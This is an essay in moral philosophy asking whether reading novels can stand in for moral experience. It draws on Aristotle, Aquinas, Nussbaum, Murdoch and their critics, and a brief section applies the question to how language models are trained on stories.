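# Can reading stories stand in for moral experience? Novels, readers and language models

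## What would it mean for a story to give someone moral experience?

Philosophers from Aristotle onward have held that people learn to judge well in practice partly by living through particular situations. Some later writers, including the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch, think novels can teach some of this judgment too. Others doubt it because well-read people seem to behave no better than anyone else. The question now also applies to language models, because developers train them on stories.

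The literary critic William Deresiewicz's account of his own reading illustrates what is in dispute. Through a friend, he got to know a group of wealthy people who dazzled him. He hung about on the edges and tried, he later wrote, to "pay for my keep with witty remarks". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *6 life lessons a male reader learned from Jane Austen*, his doubts began after the friend married a rich and well-connected girlfriend, and someone remarked that he had been working for years to get inside. Deresiewicz began to notice how badly these people sometimes treated others. He was rereading Jane Austen's *Mansfield Park* around then, and they reminded him of Henry and Mary Crawford, whose charm hides considerable vanity. He decided he had fallen for a myth about the upper classes, and he tried to be more considerate himself.

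It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the novel. A bystander's remark had already set him thinking, and he saw the bad treatment himself. *Mansfield Park* may have helped him make sense of what he saw, or he may have noticed the resemblance only after he had made up his mind. The evidence that he changed is his own memoir, and the reviewer for the Los Angeles Times' *Book Review* (2011) complained that readers never see him evolve and that the lessons seem "unfelt and academically constructed". Still, he came to see vanity in people he had found charming, and a novel played some part in that. Explaining what part it played requires a few definitions.

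### Prudence and particulars

Prudence is the settled ability to judge well what to do in a particular case and to act on that judgment. The Greek word is *phronesis*, which many translators translate as "practical wisdom", and it has little to do with caution about money. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls it "a true and reasoned state of capacity to act" in matters of human good and harm. He contrasts it with craft, where a deliberate mistake reflects less badly on someone's ability than an accidental one, whereas in prudence the deliberate mistake is worse.

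Particulars are the concrete people, relations and circumstances of one situation, as opposed to general rules about situations of that kind. Aristotle connects prudence with particulars because prudence guides action, and people always act in a particular case. In his example, a man who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will not make anybody healthy, while a man who knows only that chicken is wholesome has a better chance. In *Nussbaum on Moral Perception and the Priority of the Particular*, Hole describes someone who has cooked a disgusting dinner and asks their spouse how it was. The rules "be honest" and "be kind" do not settle what the spouse should say. The cook may be touchy about cooking but proud of one side dish, which the spouse can honestly praise. Or the plain truth may be kinder to this cook in the long run.

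Aristotle observes that young people can become excellent mathematicians, but nobody expects them to be prudent. A clever boy can grasp the abstractions of mathematics, but prudence requires familiarity with particulars, which comes only from years of experience. The principles of subjects like philosophy and physics also come from experience, and he remarks that the young "merely use the proper language" of these subjects without conviction. He thinks older and experienced people deserve a hearing even when they cannot prove what they say, because "experience has given them an eye".

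The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas adopted this account and developed it. In *Question 47. Prudence, considered in itself*, New Advent's text of part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he defines prudence as "right reason applied to action". He argues that nobody can apply one thing to another without knowing both, so the prudent person must know the general principle and also the single case. One objection is that single cases are infinite in number, so no mind can take them all in. Aquinas answers that experience reduces them to a finite number of things that generally happen, and that knowing these is enough for human purposes. He also divides prudence into three acts: taking counsel, judging what one has found, and commanding, which means putting the judgment into effect. Command is the chief act, so a person who deliberates well but then does nothing has failed at the main part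 of prudence.

In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition), Aquinas lists memory and docility among the eight components of prudence. He includes memory because people making practical decisions have to go by what happens in most cases. They can learn this only from experience, which is the product of many memories. On this view, a prudent person uses remembered cases to reason about the future.

Aquinas uses "docility" to mean readiness to learn practical judgment from others, and the word does not imply meekness. He argues that practical matters vary endlessly and no one can consider them all, so everyone, even the learned, needs teaching, above all from older people of sound judgment. In that discussion he does not ask whether docility towards a novelist could replace lived experience.

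### Noticing, at first and second hand

Moral perception is noticing which features of a situation matter morally, before any rule is applied. *Attentional Moral Perception* (Vance and Werner, 2022) quotes a much-used example from the philosopher Laurence Blum. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train, and a woman in her thirties is standing near them with two fairly full shopping bags. John is aware of her but pays her no special attention, while Joan sees that she is uncomfortable. John may accept every principle that Joan accepts, but he doesn't apply them because nothing in the carriage has struck him as calling for one. In *Moral perception and particularity* (2010), Blum blames moral philosophers' neglect of moral perception on their preoccupation with rules, choice and obligation, and credits Murdoch with drawing attention to the subject.

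Perception in this sense means what a person attends to. Philosophers also use "moral perception" for a more contentious idea. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* discusses the claim that someone who comes upon a stranger hurting an old person for fun can literally perceive that the act is wrong. The case for novels does not depend on this claim. A reader could learn to notice a wince, and to give it weight, without seeing wrongness the way one sees that a traffic light is red.

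Vicarious experience is familiarity with a kind of situation gained from an account of it instead of from living through it. It can come from case notes, gossip or a grandmother's memories of a war. Nussbaum argues, in a passage quoted in *Ethics, Literature, and (internally) Deliberative Democracy* (2012), that without fiction our experience is "too confined and too parochial". Vicarious experience lets a reader learn about a ruinous marriage without having to live through one. Its defect is that the reader doesn't have to notice what matters unaided. In the subway case, Joan had to pick out the woman's discomfort in a carriage full of coats, faces and advertisements, while readers of Blum's paragraph have it pointed out to them.

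Arguments about stories often shift between narrative, fiction and literature, so these terms need separating too. A narrative is an account of connected events, true or invented. The literary scholar H. Porter Abbott, quoted in *Ethics, Literature, and (internally) Deliberative Democracy*, points out that everybody makes narratives many times a day. Fiction is narrative about people or events that the author made up and does not present as fact. Literature is writing that readers value for its craft, and it need not be fiction. George Orwell's *Homage to Catalonia*, for example, is literature about a war he fought in, while a made-up scenario in a staff training manual is fiction but not literature. Defenders of the novel usually have good novels in mind, so what they say about Henry James may not apply to the training scenario.

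### Four claims that people run together

Someone who believes that stories give moral experience may mean that they give moral knowledge, train moral perception, change feeling and motive, or improve conduct. Deresiewicz believes Austen's novels did all four for him. He learned that wealth and interesting thoughts have no particular connection, and he came to see his friends as Crawfords. His feelings changed too. Reading *Emma*, he had found the talkative Miss Bates as tedious as the heroine does, but when Emma insults her in company he recognised "my own ugly face", as The Christian Science Monitor quotes him. In an interview in Penguin Random House's *Readers Guide*, he says that *Pride and Prejudice* taught him that feelings rest on perceptions, which can be mistaken, and that Austen changed how he handles conflict in his marriage.

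These claims may all be true of him, but they are separate. We can see this by adding a few more passengers to Blum's subway carriage.

Suppose a man finishes a novel about a worn-out shop assistant, convinced that he owes tired strangers consideration. He could write a good essay about it. But now he is sitting opposite the woman with the bags, deep in his next novel, and does not notice her. The story gave him knowledge but did not change his perception, so he is like Aristotle's man who knows all about light meats but cannot recognise one.

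A pickpocket in the same carriage sees at once that the woman is tired and that both her hands are full. He may be as perceptive as Joan, and he could have learned to notice such things from Balzac's novels, but he has no wish to help. Aristotle calls the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set "cleverness", and he thinks it admirable when the goal is noble and "mere smartness" when it is not. He holds that prudence requires both cleverness and goodness. Aquinas allows that we may speak of "a prudent robber", but only because the robber resembles a prudent person. Vance and Werner likewise say that perceptual attunement alone does not make a person virtuous.

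Vance and Werner associate the philosopher John McDowell with the view that the virtuous person's way of perceiving can itself move her to act. A defender of that view could answer the pickpocket example by saying that the pickpocket registers the same facts as Joan but does not see them, as she does, as a reason to stand up. This preserves the link between perception and motive. But if perception includes being moved, then showing that readers of novels pick up more social detail no longer shows that novels have trained their moral perception, since the pickpocket also picks up plenty of social detail.

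Further down the carriage another passenger notices the woman, feels sorry for her, and wants her to have a seat. But she stays seated herself because she is sure somebody nearer will get up. Her feelings and motives are good. In Aquinas's terms she has taken counsel and judged well but "fails to make an effective command", and he counts such prudence as imperfect. Readers are always somewhat in her position, since they can't step into *Emma* and be kind to Miss Bates. Aristotle uses the name "understanding" for sound judgment about what somebody else says on practical matters, and he distinguishes it from prudence because understanding only judges, whereas prudence issues commands. Much of what a good reader does with a character's troubles looks more like understanding than prudence.

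Conduct can also improve without any of the rest. A boy might give up his seat because the hero of his favourite adventure series always does, without noticing that the woman was tired or caring whether she was. Aristotle observes that people may do just acts unwillingly, in ignorance, or for some other reason, and not be just. So even a reliable finding that a story makes people more helpful would not show that it had made them prudent.

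Evidence for one of these claims therefore does not necessarily support the next. The psychiatrist Robert Coles taught novels for years to medical, law and business students at Harvard. He writes in *The Call of Stories* that the teaching helped his clinical work with children by reminding him how complex and ambiguous a life can be, and that his psychiatric categories were not the only way to view it. This is useful testimony from a professional about perception, but showing that he treated the children better as a result would require evidence about the children.

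### How a language model meets a story

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word, in a text. Given *Emma* up to the moment when the heroine insults Miss Bates, it assigns some probability to the words Austen wrote next. During training, a procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the actual words a little more probable. It repeats this piece by piece, an enormous number of times. Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a vast body of text that includes novels, manuals, news reports and forum arguments. In midtraining, they train it further on documents they have selected, which may include synthetic documents, meaning stories and other texts written by a model. In post-training, they shape its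 behaviour as an assistant, partly by having it predict examples of good replies and often also by scoring its own replies. A story can enter at any of these stages, as one novel among millions of documents or as a scene written specifically to show an assistant behaving well.

For a language model, the question is what it has after training on stories that it did not have before. The same four claims apply, with some adjustment. A model may be able to explain what was wrong with Emma's remark, which would be knowledge. Perception would be noticing the detail that matters when nobody has pointed to it, such as a user's passing mention of a sick mother in a long request about train times. Whether anything in a model deserves the words "feeling" and "motive" is disputed, but one can ask whether it leans steadily towards some outcomes and away from others when the setting changes. Conduct is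 what it does when it has a task to carry out and the means to do harm. As with readers, one claim can be true without the others, so a model that explains Emma's fault perfectly might still humiliate a tiresome user.

Deresiewicz could compare the Crawfords with people he had met. A model that has only been pretrained on text has no such acquaintances, and it learned about rich friends the same way it learned about Henry and Mary Crawford, by predicting text. For a person, the question is whether stories can add to the experience that prudence requires. Such a model has no experience for them to add to, so the question becomes whether accounts of other people's lives could be enough on their own.

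## What does Nussbaum say novels teach?

In 1980, Martha Nussbaum read a paper on Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl* to the American Philosophical Association. This seemed odd for a young philosopher, because most of her colleagues worked on Kant's theory of duty or on utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much welfare they produce, and they used novels mainly to get undergraduates interested. In *Literature and Ethical Theory*, Nussbaum (2003) recalls that attitude and restates the position she has held since. She thinks certain novels belong inside moral philosophy, because nobody can judge one of its main theories fairly without them. She also thinks that reading them well is itself a moral activity. If she is right, someone reading James is practising that activity and not only taking in information, as they would from a textbook.

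### The argument of *Love's Knowledge*

The fullest statement is *Love's Knowledge*, in which Nussbaum (1990) collected her essays on philosophy and literature. She spreads the argument over fourteen essays and does not number its steps, but it comes to this:

1. Values are plural. The things worth caring about differ in kind, and no single scale measures them all.
2. Particulars have priority over rules. People should correct their rules by their judgments of cases, more than the other way round.
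3. Emotions help people see what matters in a situation.
4. A writer's form and style already express a view of what matters, whatever the sentences assert.
5. So a writer can state some moral truths fully only in a form like the novel's.

The premise about values is that goods differ in kind, not only in amount. If pleasure were the only thing of value, a friend, a dinner and a novel would matter only for the pleasure they gave, and any of them could be replaced by another that gave as much. Hole illustrates the case against this view with the pleasures of a fascinating book and a delicious meal, which plainly differ in kind. He adds that Nussbaum offers the argument as a reason to doubt that all goods can be measured on a single scale, not as a proof. A utilitarian can answer that two pleasures may feel quite different and still be comparable in size, as a pillow and a brick can weigh the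 same.

Nussbaum argues more fully for putting particulars first. She thinks a rule has authority only so far as it gives the right answer in particular cases, and that no rule meant for many cases can do that very well. Rules leave out unexpected features. A doctor who knows the textbooks still meets patients whose symptoms are not in them. Rules also leave out context. In Hole's version of an example from Aristotle, the right dinner for Milo the wrestler depends on his size, his training and whether he has a match the next day. Finally, rules leave out the value of a particular person. Maggie Verver, the heroine of *The Golden Bowl*, loves her father, and a replica with all his describable qualities could not replace him. Nussbaum therefore treats principles as summaries of good past judgments, useful as rules of thumb and always open to revision.

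Nussbaum holds that feelings are "essential and central" to understanding any important ethical question, as quoted in Aoudjit's review *Love's Knowledge*. The title essay of the book itself takes its main case from Proust. His narrator has calmly concluded that he no longer loves Albertine, and then he hears that she has left. He learns from the pain that his conclusion was wrong. Nussbaum doubts that pain is as reliable a guide as Proust makes it, but she accepts that a person without the feeling would have missed a fact.

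The premise about form is the least familiar. Nussbaum holds that every choice of style expresses "a sense of life and of value", a phrase from the book quoted in *Martha Nussbaum and the Moral Life of Middlemarch* (Maitzen, 2006). In one stock example, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. By giving nobody a name, a history or a face, the philosopher who writes it directs attention to the numbers before making any argument. By contrast, Nussbaum points out in a passage quoted in First Things' *Martha Nussbaum, Poets' Defender*, the ancient Greeks saw dramatic poetry and ethical inquiry as two ways of pursuing one question, how human beings should live.

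The premises about values, particulars and emotions cannot establish the conclusion without the premise about form, because anyone can state them in ordinary prose. Nussbaum does, and Aristotle held something like all of them and wrote dry treatises. The premise about form adds that a flat, general style works against an author who wants to say that details and feelings matter. That makes such prose awkward for the purpose, but not yet inadequate. To reach "only in a form like the novel's", she also needs the priority of particulars. If whether an act was right depends on fine details of the situation, then a writer who leaves those details out has described a different act.

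This supports the conclusion much better for some truths than for others. It may take many pages to convey that "this daughter treated this father well, in this way", while "details matter" can be stated briefly, though a reader may need many pages to appreciate it fully. In 2003 Nussbaum made the general point more mildly, saying that we "probably cannot see all the merits" of an Aristotelian theory if we read only abstract writing.

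### Maggie and her father agree to part

Nussbaum's main example, Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, tests the claim about detail. Zheng summarizes the plot in *Prototype theory and the importance of literary form for moral imagination*. Maggie is the daughter of Adam Verver, a rich American widower living in London. She marries Amerigo, a poor Italian prince, without knowing that he and her best friend, Charlotte Stant, were once lovers. Fearing that her father will be lonely, she persuades him to marry Charlotte. Father and daughter still spend most of their time together, and their neglected spouses resume the affair. Maggie finds out and ends it by getting her father to take Charlotte to America, without ever telling him or Charlotte what she knows.

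Nussbaum (1985), in *'Finely Aware and Richly Responsible'*, reprinted in *Love's Knowledge*, concentrates on the conversation in which father and daughter arrive at this, on a bench in the park of his country house. Maggie wants her husband to herself, which means losing her father, and she cannot ask him to go. She talks instead about love, and says that people who love most deeply are beyond jealousy and nothing can pull them down. Adam hears the passion in this and pictures her, in James's words, as a creature "floating and shining in a warm summer sea". He notices that his daughter is a grown woman, happy in a kind of love that he may never have given or received, and he takes pleasure in it. A little later he jokingly threatens that if she goes on like this, he and Charlotte will ship back to American City, his home town in the United States.

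Maggie notices that her father is using the joke to offer to leave and to make it look like his own whim, so that she doesn't have to ask and he doesn't have to hear why. She also realizes that pitying him would spoil the offer. She comes to see him as "a great and deep and high little man", someone to be proud of rather than an old father she is abandoning. They embrace, and neither cries or mentions the affair.

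The paraphrase "Adam accepted that his daughter had grown up, and offered to move away" is accurate, but it would also fit a father who said the same words sulkily or with a martyr's sigh. Nussbaum argues that much of the good in Adam's act lies in how he sees Maggie at that moment. Without the delight in his picture of her, he might still emigrate, but his act would be less generous. Readers learn how generous he is by responding to the picture themselves, so a writer who replaces it with "accepted" leaves out part of what happened.

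Zheng runs a similar test on the earlier conversation in which Maggie persuades her father to marry. The summary "he agrees to get married just to keep Maggie from worrying" makes Adam look irresponsible towards his future wife. The full dialogue is harder to judge. Maggie talks as if she were working the idea out on the spot, although she has already chosen the bride, while Adam sees through her, teases her a little and gives in. Yet this description is also a paraphrase, and it restores much of what the summary left out, so the loss seems to be a matter of degree. Zheng observes that although Nussbaum says one should quote the whole novel to judge Maggie, she does not do so herself.

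Nussbaum compares Maggie in this conversation to an actress who has to improvise her role. The comparison is meant to show how constrained she is. An actress with a script can deliver her next line however badly the others are playing, but one who improvises has to fit what the others have just said, the character she has been playing and the story so far. Maggie comes to the bench with commitments she does not reconsider: a daughter owes her father care and gratitude, a wife owes her husband loyalty, and one does not humiliate people. She has to find out what would count as keeping them with this man, on this afternoon. Nussbaum finds the same lesson in the Assinghams, a married couple who watch the affair from outside. Fanny notices everything and is tempted to treat it as a spectacle, while her husband has blunt rules and notices little, and they judge best when they talk to each other.

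Aoudjit argues that if Maggie is moral at all, it is because she forgave her husband or restored two marriages, and either way she followed established moral rules. Her tact, he thinks, could just as well be hypocrisy. But if Maggie had exposed Charlotte in front of the servants and ordered her out of the house, she would also have restored the marriages, and few people would call that equally good. Aoudjit is right, though, that readers need some rule to tell tact from manipulation, since the two can look the same.

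Hole raises a related difficulty. Someone looking for the right food at a buffet must already have some idea of what the right food is. If Nussbaum says that people simply see the value in particulars, she cannot explain how two people who see different values could settle their disagreement. If she says instead that they see particulars in the light of principles that have become second nature, she can easily explain this, but particulars no longer come first. Hole advises her to take the second option. That option fits Nussbaum's reading of the bench scene fairly well, because Maggie knows what to look for because of her commitments and learns from the conversation what they require, but it makes the priority of particulars a more modest doctrine than it first appears.

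Charlotte is the larger problem. When the Ververs make their farewell visit in London, Maggie and her father look round at her furniture and pictures, with Charlotte and the Prince sitting among them, and Adam remarks that she has some good things. Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, uses this passage as an example of treating people as things. She says she would be more ready to call James's characters "evil" than any others she discusses there, including a sexually violent man from a pornographic novel. So Maggie and Adam, who see each other so finely on the bench, can also see their spouses as antiques they have collected. Nussbaum answers that James wrote the novel to provoke this criticism. That seems fair to James, but it means that readers cannot learn good perception by copying Maggie's and have to notice what she leaves out.

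### More life than one person gets

Nussbaum's remark that experience without fiction is too confined has two parts. Novels introduce readers to people and predicaments they would never otherwise meet. They also let readers go more slowly and look more closely than people usually can when something is happening to them. Someone reading about Maggie's marriage, for example, can pay more attention to how jealousy works than a husband who suspects his wife can.

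Readers also have no personal stake in a novel's events. In her own life, a person's fears and wishes distort what she sees, but Nussbaum thinks a novel lets her attend to people without wanting to own them or needing to protect herself from them. While reading, she exercises astuteness and mercy, which she "may then at least aim at" in her own life, where bias makes both harder. This is close to Murdoch's idea of attention, a patient and loving look that corrects self-centred fantasy, and Nussbaum counts Murdoch as an ally.

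Nussbaum's account also partly addresses the worry that vicarious experience spares readers the work of noticing. James tells readers much less about Adam's joke than Blum tells them about the woman on the subway, so they have to work out what Adam is doing, as Maggie does. Nussbaum says that a novel like this "does not simply represent ethical deliberation, it incites it". The weakness is that readers practise without jealousy and fear, which are a large part of what makes good judgment difficult.

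Nussbaum (1989), in *Reading for Life*, describes how a book might change someone even after they finish reading it. Her example is Dickens's David Copperfield, a beaten and lonely boy who finds his dead father's novels in a small upstairs room and keeps company with their heroes. She follows the critic Wayne Booth in treating this as a kind of friendship. David spends hours wanting and imagining things alongside these characters, and he grows up with the curiosity and generosity he practised with them. Friends can also be a bad influence, and she notes that Dickens's readers sometimes love a morally defective character too much to judge him rigorously. Elsewhere in *Love's Knowledge*, she adds that books can make people self-absorbed and that readers also need real people.

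### Novels for judges and citizens

In *Poetic Justice* (1995) Nussbaum moves from private life to public decisions. The book grew out of a class for law students at the University of Chicago, where many legal scholars analysed law with the tools of economics. Much of it concerns Dickens's *Hard Times*. In one scene a teacher tells Sissy Jupe, a circus performer's daughter, that only twenty-five people in a town of a million starve to death in the streets each year, and asks what she makes of that proportion. Sissy says it must be just as hard on those who starve, however many others there are. The teacher marks this as a mistake. Nussbaum thinks he needs what Sissy knows, because he cannot add up people's welfare without knowing what their lives are like from the inside.

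OnFiction's *Martha Nussbaum and Judicious Spectator* (2008) notes that the book starts from the spectator described by the economist and philosopher Adam Smith. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith asks people to judge a situation as a well-informed, sympathetic spectator would, who is not personally involved. The spectator first imagines being in the other person's place, then assesses the resulting feelings from his own position. The two steps can give different results, so the spectator does more than copy other people's feelings. Smith gives the example of a man who has lost his reason and is laughing and singing. The spectator feels sorry for him because he can see what the man has lost. Nussbaum stresses that Smith uses the spectator to separate proper emotions from improper ones, and that the spectator is nevertheless "rich in emotion".

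She argues that novel readers are already in this position, since they care what happens to the characters but have no stake in it. Reading is therefore practice for people who must make decisions about strangers. West (1997), in *Law and Fancy*, describes the court cases Nussbaum has in mind. A judge reviewing a law against homosexual sex needs to understand what it does to the people it threatens. In a harassment case, the judge must decide whether a pattern of behaviour would reasonably disturb a woman working there. In a third case, the judge must weigh what the state's failure to act meant for a violently abused four-year-old. Most judges have not experienced any of these things themselves. Richard Posner, the judge and legal economist to whom Nussbaum dedicated the book, later attacked this view of literature, and she replied.

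West is sympathetic to Nussbaum's view but doubts that practice in feeling for characters carries over to real people. One summer she cried over a newspaper report of two children who drowned in Chesapeake Bay, and also teared up over a boy who drowns there in a novel. She thought she responded to both because she had young children and was afraid of deep water, and she did not think novels had taught her to feel for the real children. West grants that novels can inform readers about people they would otherwise know nothing of, but she thinks Nussbaum asserts without proof that reading also strengthens the capacity for sympathy. West's memory of one summer can't refute that claim either, because it is a claim about causes and needs evidence about readers.

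West's other objection would hold even if the training worked. A judge who has vividly imagined one suffering person may give that person too much weight against a large group nobody has described. Sissy's answer is a good reply to a teacher who thinks twenty-five deaths are negligible, but it does not help an official who must choose between saving those twenty-five and saving forty others. Nussbaum can reply that the judicious spectator sympathises, then steps back and takes everyone into account, but stepping back requires something besides sympathy. She accepts this in her 2003 essay, where she says that novelists attend to some people more than others, readers are usually drawn to characters like themselves, and novels therefore need theories "as allies" to correct the imbalance.

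The reviewer for the London Review of Books doubts that Smith is the right authority for Nussbaum to cite. In the reviewer's reading, Smith's spectator represents the good sense of educated Scots in 1759 and approves of whatever they found proper. Nussbaum wants a sympathy that can override convention, which a judge might need when the convention is to despise the defendant. If the reviewer is right about Smith, Nussbaum has attributed her own idea to him. The idea could still be sound, but Nussbaum would have to explain where the spectator's standards come from.

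### Which novels does she mean?

In a 2003 footnote, Nussbaum says she tries to avoid claims about "literature" or even "novels" as such, and speaks only of "a few works that I love" and others that may share their relevant properties. She has not always kept to this. In *Poetic Justice*, as quoted in the London Review of Books, she says that the novel as a genre, because of its structure, generally builds empathy and compassion in ways that matter for citizenship. The reviewer had just read Céline's *Death on the Instalment Plan*, a novel full of quacks and vomiting, and wondered which civic virtues it had improved. Jane Austen's work doesn't fit the claim well either, since she plainly does not regard Elizabeth Bennet and her mother as moral equals.

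The footnote is the safer version, and Nussbaum herself gives a good reason for it. She writes that for every person who comes to embrace people with mental disabilities through Faulkner or Dickens, dozens will find crude stereotypes of them confirmed in other books. Hanel and Jansen point out that Nussbaum therefore has her "wrong books", much as Mr Gradgrind, the fact-loving utilitarian of *Hard Times*, has his. They also ask why television soaps or rap music might not do for other people what novels did for her. Her premises allow this, provided the soaps or music have the properties her argument relies on, namely the detail, feeling and form she found in the books she happened to love.

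But someone has to choose the books, and Nussbaum says that readers need at least rough theoretical principles to do this, because their loves are "infected" by racism, sexism and much else. This invites the charge that she picks novels that suit her ethics and then cites them in its support. Maitzen makes this charge when she writes that Nussbaum "ends up at James because her alternative moral theory begins there".

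Nussbaum concedes that reading James counts as good moral exercise only on a roughly Aristotelian view of what morality involves, and that a committed utilitarian has no independent reason to look for ethical understanding in his novels. She replies that she quotes James to help readers test Aristotle's view, not to prove it right. She thinks people should do ethics by comparing their convictions with the best version of each main theory, and revising the convictions or the theories where they conflict. Utilitarians such as Henry Sidgwick accepted this procedure, as did the Kantian John Rawls. A fair test of the Aristotelian theory requires seeing what it is like to live by perception and feeling, and she thinks James shows this better than any treatise.

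That defence works, but it supports only a narrower conclusion, that novels are part of the case for one theory, which readers may still reject. Presumably rival theories deserve to be presented through novels too. A Kantian could ask for a novel about someone who keeps a promise and suffers terribly for it, and a utilitarian could ask for one about a tireless public health official.

### *Middlemarch* instead of James

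Maitzen accepts the premise about form and uses it to criticize James. Nussbaum praises him for giving up the all-knowing narrator and sharing his characters' confusion. Maitzen thinks James only hides his control. He keeps readers inside one limited mind at a time, gives no judgment of his own and withholds what they would need to form theirs. His late style is so difficult that it shuts most people out, which fits poorly with Nussbaum's hope for books that everyone can read and discuss as friends. And a reader who learned from him to value fine perception above all might never decide anything or, in Aquinas's terms, might take counsel endlessly and never command.

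Nussbaum's example is George Eliot's *Middlemarch*. In a well-known passage, the narrator describes a polished steel surface with tiny scratches running in all directions. When someone holds a candle to it, the scratches seem to form circles around the flame. Eliot explains that the scratches stand for events and the candle for a person's egoism. She applies this to the vain Rosamond Vincy, but she has just told readers to hold up the candle themselves, so they have seen the false circles too.

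Eliot does something similar with Casaubon, a cold and unlikeable scholar who has learned that his heart may kill him. Readers first see him from a distance, as a black figure pacing a garden path. Then Eliot moves from "We must all die" to "I must die—and soon", and by the time she returns to Casaubon, her readers have briefly imagined being in his place. Maitzen argues that readers, who haven't forgotten his faults, now have to judge him and feel for him at once, and that Eliot has made them practise this through the paragraph's structure.

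James complained of the majesty of authors who stand above their characters, and Nussbaum follows him and leaves Eliot out for that reason. Maitzen answers that Eliot's narrator is more like a teacher. The narrator learned the candle experiment from a friend and shows readers how to repeat it. To learn from her, readers need what Aquinas called docility, a readiness to be taught.

Nussbaum could accept most of Maitzen's argument without giving up much. She claims to speak only of a few novels, and if *Middlemarch* trains judgment through its form, that supports her general view. She could also defend James's difficulty, since seeing people accurately is hard and a narrator who explains everyone's motives does the noticing for her readers. Maitzen also treats James less thoroughly than Eliot. She analyses no passage from *The Golden Bowl*, partly to save space for *Middlemarch*, and relies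 on other critics to show how obscure it is. On prudence, though, Maitzen's argument seems stronger. Prudence ends in a decision, and Eliot gives readers more practice in reaching a verdict while still seeing the other person's side, whereas James gives them more practice in finding out what the situation is.

### Would a good philosophical example do as well?

A sceptic might accept everything Nussbaum says about detail and still ask why we need novels to supply it. Hole explained moral perception in ordinary philosophical prose, using the example of a bad dinner, and Blum did the same with a subway carriage. A philosopher with some talent could write ten good pages about a father and daughter on a bench.

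In *Love's Knowledge*, Nussbaum says that philosophers' examples usually lack the particularity, plot and open-endedness of good fiction. A philosopher writes an example to make a point, so the features that matter have already been selected, and readers get no practice in selecting them. If the philosopher put back the irrelevant detail and the uncertainty, the result would be fiction. In 2003 she made a separate point about time. An Aristotelian theory is about a person's whole life and about traits that develop slowly. Maggie's tact on the bench means what it does because readers have watched her being naive for several hundred pages, which a ten-page example couldn't reproduce.

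Zheng agrees that novels are necessary but thinks Nussbaum never quite explains why, and suggests that the reason is ambiguity. Psychologists since Eleanor Rosch in the 1970s have found that people sort things by their resemblance to a typical case, so that a robin seems more of a bird than a penguin does. On this account, "father" and "daughter" also lack sharp boundaries, and rules that use such words do not settle what to do about a pair as unusual as the Ververs. Novelists can keep this ambiguity, which philosophers are expected to remove.

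Graded ratings cannot show that moral concepts are vague, because people give them even for categories with sharp boundaries. In one experiment that Zheng describes, people rated 2 and 8 as "more even" than 34 or 106, though all four numbers are even. Similarly, Adam is an unusual father, but he is no less Maggie's father for that. It is unclear how much she owes him, but that is a question about duties rather than the meaning of the word "father".

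The points about selection and time are more convincing, but they don't apply only to novels. A long, honest biography also follows a person over decades and includes details without marking which ones matter. West reports that Nussbaum gives history and film a smaller role than realistic novels. Her reason, taken from Aristotle, is that historians tell what did happen, while poets tell the kind of thing that might, which leads readers to think about their own lives. But readers of biographies do that too. Her argument shows fairly well that a person learning to judge needs long, detailed accounts of other people as well as principles, but it gives much less reason to think those accounts must be fictional.

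## How does Murdoch think art changes what we see?

Nussbaum thinks readers need to know more particular people and situations than one life supplies. Iris Murdoch thought that people misjudge even the ones in front of them, because they are preoccupied with themselves. More acquaintance would not correct this, since a resentful son can misjudge a father he has known for forty years. He needs to look at his father without thinking about his own injuries, and Murdoch believed that great art gives people practice in looking at things that way.

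Murdoch taught philosophy at Oxford until 1963 and wrote novels, one of which won the Booker Prize. *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) collects three of her essays from the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, the book is by far the main source for philosophers who write about her.

### The self and its daydreams

Murdoch takes from Freud a picture of the mind as self-centred and hard for its owner to understand. Gomes (2026), in *Iris Murdoch on God and Good*, notes that she presents this as a secular version of original sin. He adds that elsewhere in her book she assumes much the same picture based on ordinary experience, without mentioning Freud. So a reader who distrusts psychoanalysis can still accept it, for example after noticing how much of the day they spend imagining conversations in which they come off well.

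Murdoch calls what such a mind produces fantasy. *The Sublime and the Good* (Murdoch, 1959) describes how people can be so enclosed in a world of their own that they turn whatever enters it into "dream objects". For example, someone may see a colleague only as the man who stole a promotion, and overlook that he also has a sick child. Murdoch uses "imagination" for the opposite of fantasy, the effort to picture somebody as existing apart from oneself.

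Sometimes a sight interrupts the fantasy without any effort from us. In a passage that Aesthetics Today discusses, Murdoch is looking out of her window, anxious and resentful, when she sees a hovering kestrel. For a moment she thinks only about the kestrel, and afterwards her grievance seems less important. Other people rarely have this effect, because our grievances are usually about them. Looking at them properly takes an effort that Murdoch calls "attention", a word she borrowed from the French philosopher Simone Weil.

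She thinks this effort largely decides how people act. A person can choose only among the options she sees, so most of the choosing is over by the time she has to decide. The Dorsey Post's *Magnetic and inexhaustible reality* quotes Murdoch as saying that acting well when the time comes depends partly, perhaps largely, on "our habitual objects of attention". Someone who reads novels for two hours a night has made them habitual objects of attention, so on this view it matters which ones she reads.

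### A mother-in-law looks again

The best-known example in the book concerns a woman who does nothing that anyone could observe. It comes from the first essay, *The Idea of Perfection*, published in The Yale Review in 1964. Murdoch argues there mainly against the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who held that an act must make a recognizable change in the world. He thought that reflection that doesn't end in action or judgment is only musing. Murdoch compares the resulting picture of morality to a visit to a shop, where the customer inspects the goods and chooses. On this picture, his inner life has no moral importance.

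Her counterexample is a mother, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, pert, tiresomely juvenile and sometimes rude. She also dislikes D's accent and clothes. But M is very correct and behaves beautifully to D throughout. Murdoch supposes that the young couple have emigrated, or that D has died, so that anything else that happens must happen in M's mind.

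Instead of settling into her grievance, M tells herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and delightfully youthful rather than childish. M's behaviour stays the same because there was never anything wrong with it.

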